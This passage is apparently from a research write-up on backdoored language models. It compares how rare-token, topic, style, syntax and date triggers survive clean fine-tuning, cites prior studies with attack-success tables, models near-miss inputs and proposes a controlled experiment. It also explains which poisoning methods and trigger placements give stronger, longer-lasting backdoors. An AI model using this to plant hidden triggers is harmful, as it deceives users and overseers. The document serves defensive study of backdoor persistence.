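Clean text can differ from a distributional trigger in style, syntax or date. If the trigger is biblical English, for example, the model may have a feature for that style that is inactive on modern text, in which case the trigger is as well protected as a rare word. The argument that distributional triggers are the most exposed, because all clean text has some style, syntax and date, does not account for this difference.

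The model could instead encode style along a single direction, with modern text at −1 and biblical text at +1. Suppose the backdoor's score is a weight times this value. Clean training that lowers the score on modern text by 0.2 must raise the weight by 0.2, which also raises the score on biblical text by 0.2. The overlap is then large and negative, and training the model away from the backdoor response on modern text strengthens the backdoor. In toy models, features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, which suggests that this arrangement is possible.

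Triggers based on the date of the events in a text are a harder case, because the clean data may include the trigger. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors that respond to news from after the model's training cutoff. Fine-tuning data made up of older text doesn't contain this trigger, but data that include recent news with normal outputs train the model directly against the backdoor, so this no longer counts as clean fine-tuning.

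Training on recent news could also change which events the model treats as future ones. The backdoor would then stop responding to the original test headlines but might still respond to later events. To tell this apart from forgetting, researchers would also have to test headlines from after the new data.

#### Style and syntax

For style and syntax, most of the evidence concerns whether a model learns the backdoor at all. Xu and colleagues compared several triggers in FLAN-T5 before any further training. They poisoned a small share of the examples without changing any labels and put each trigger either in the text to be classified or in the instruction. ASR, averaged over the four datasets, was:

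| Trigger | In the text | In the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 17% | 23% |
| Fixed sentence | 21% | 36% |
| Biblical style | 17% | 88% |
| Unusual syntax | 46% | 86% |

The same style produced an ASR of 17% in one place and 88% in the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that these models respond more strongly to instructions than to the text. In a comparison of how fast these backdoors fade, they would start at very different strengths. *AdvBDGen* (2024) describes a similar problem in models trained on human preferences, which may not learn style triggers reliably when few examples are poisoned.

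The poisoning method also matters. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports that changing the labels of poisoned examples gives a comparable or higher attack success rate with at least 25 times fewer poisoned examples. Zeng and colleagues counted features inside backdoored models and found that the count depended more on the poisoning method than on whether the trigger was a rare token, a phrase or a style.

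### Why the existing comparisons do not settle the question

None of the experiments described above varies the trigger type while holding the model, behaviour, initial ASR and clean data fixed. The table lists the closest comparisons and what else differed in each.

| Study | Triggers compared | Result | Confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | Rare strings and company names | Both at 100% after fine-tuning | No room to see a difference; both rare in the clean data |
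| Hu and colleagues | Rare string and ordinary file paths | 10.5% and 92.7% after clean training | The model learned the rare string poorly; the tests differed |
| *Sleeper Agents* | Stated year and deployment tag | Both survived | Different behaviours; both triggers had fixed wording |
| Xu and colleagues | Plausible instructions and other phrases | Average losses of about 8 and 1 points | Different datasets, target labels and initial ASR |
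| *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* | Short and long triggers | Nearly ineffective and above 80% | Length, wording and position changed together |
| *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* | Rare tokens and tokens chosen to align gradients | 70% and 100% | Backdoor strength may have differed despite equal ASR |
| Das and colleagues | Fixed tokens and topics | Removal methods weakened both | No plain clean fine-tuning; the fixed tokens appeared only in prompts about the topic |

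A fair comparison of triggers also has to keep the behaviour fixed, because in Bouger and colleagues' experiments the behaviour strongly affected which backdoors disappeared together.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* already contains the triggers needed for such a comparison. In a single set-up, it includes the word "BadMagic", a long random string, biblical and Shakespearean style, and two sentence structures. The paper uses these backdoors to test a removal method, but each could also be put through the same clean fine-tuning.

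### Near-misses

A near-miss is an input that resembles the trigger but should get a normal response. For a backdoor that responds to the year 2024, a coding request that gives the year as 2022 is a near-miss. Clean data are more likely to contain near-misses for a semantic trigger than for a nonsense string. Training on them might weaken the backdoor, if the model generalises from the near-miss to the trigger, or it might teach the model to tell the two apart, so that the backdoor responds more narrowly to the trigger.

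Suppose a linear model gives clean inputs a score of −0.5, and the backdoor fires when the score is above zero. The trigger adds two amounts to the score, one shared with near-misses and one specific to the trigger. If clean training brings near-misses back to −0.5 while other clean inputs stay there, it removes the shared amount but leaves the specific one.

| Backdoor | Shared part | Specific part | Near-miss before | Trigger before | Near-miss after | Trigger after |
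|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Narrow | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

Both backdoors respond equally strongly to the trigger at first, but near-misses switch off only the broad one. The narrow one survives and becomes slightly more selective. In this model, near-misses alone cannot strengthen the response to the trigger, because they never activate the specific part. Clean data did strengthen a backdoor in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues, but their model was also training on poisoned examples.

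Researchers can estimate how broad a backdoor is by testing slightly altered versions of its trigger. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* did this with synonyms and partial triggers. Xu and colleagues used an encoded or compressed instruction as the trigger and found that its first 10% was still enough for a high attack success rate. So a trigger that looks like random characters can still be broad, and counting only exact matches in the clean data would understate its support overlap.

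During clean training, Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally on inputs containing a phrase that looks similar to the trigger but differs from it. In Pythia, poisoning lowered this accuracy somewhat. Clean pretraining then quickly restored it to almost 100%, while the attack success rate (ASR) fell much more slowly. The backdoor appeared to become more specific to the exact trigger before it faded, although ordinary pretraining text would rarely contain phrases resembling the trigger.

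Clean training may have weakened the model's responses to the trigger and to near-misses equally, without sharpening the boundary between them. Suppose the log-odds of switching to German are 4 for the true trigger and 0 for a near-miss, or probabilities of 98% and 50%. If clean training lowers both log-odds by 2, the probabilities fall to 88% and 12%. Near-trigger accuracy then rises from 50% to 88%, while ASR falls by only ten points. Tracking log-odds for both kinds of input would distinguish equal weakening from real sharpening.

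Clean data can also overlap with the backdoor's behaviour instead of its trigger, as with the German questions with English answers that weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on 2,000 such examples, ASR fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions. A comparison of trigger types must therefore control for how often the clean data involve the behaviour.

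### A controlled comparison

A controlled experiment should break the link between a trigger's type and its overlap with clean data. If every rare token has low overlap and every topic has high overlap, the results cannot show which of the two matters. Each type therefore needs one trigger that is far from the clean data and one that is close to it:

| Type | Far from the clean data | Close to the clean data |
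|---|---|---|
| Token | A string whose tokens never appear | A rare pairing of two common words |
| Topic, in varied wording | Medieval shipbuilding | One national cuisine, with other cuisines in the data |
| Style | Biblical English | Formal business English, with other formal text in the data |

The clean data would contain none of the six triggers, only the neighbours of those on the right. The backdoored behaviour could be switching from English to German, which is harmless and easy to score. The six backdoors would be trained into copies of the same model until they matched in ASR, average log-odds and false-trigger rate, since Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors with the same ASR can differ greatly in strength.

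The copies would then train on the same clean text with the same optimiser and learning rate. A second clean dataset of the same size would leave out the neighbours. Repeating each combination five times would take 60 fine-tuning runs, which is feasible with a small model.

Before fine-tuning, the experimenters would record how often clean text activates each trigger's detector, how much of the direction the trigger adds lies in the span of the clean activations, the sign and size of the gradient overlap, and the model's remaining error on the clean data. During fine-tuning, they would track attack success rate, log-odds and near-trigger accuracy on new prompts. Afterwards, they would also train a few copies of the model on examples of the trigger to see whether the backdoor returns faster than a model without a backdoor can learn it.

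Style triggers need an extra control because researchers usually create them by having another model rewrite the prompts, and the backdoor may respond to other patterns in that model's writing instead of the style. Rewriting the clean test prompts with the same model in a neutral style would show whether it does.

If overlap determines forgetting, the triggers on the right should fade faster than those on the left within every type, as long as their gradient overlap is negative. Removing the neighbours from the clean data should remove most of that difference in speed. If the type of trigger matters, the two style triggers should fade at rates closer to each other than to the rate of a token or topic trigger with similar overlap.
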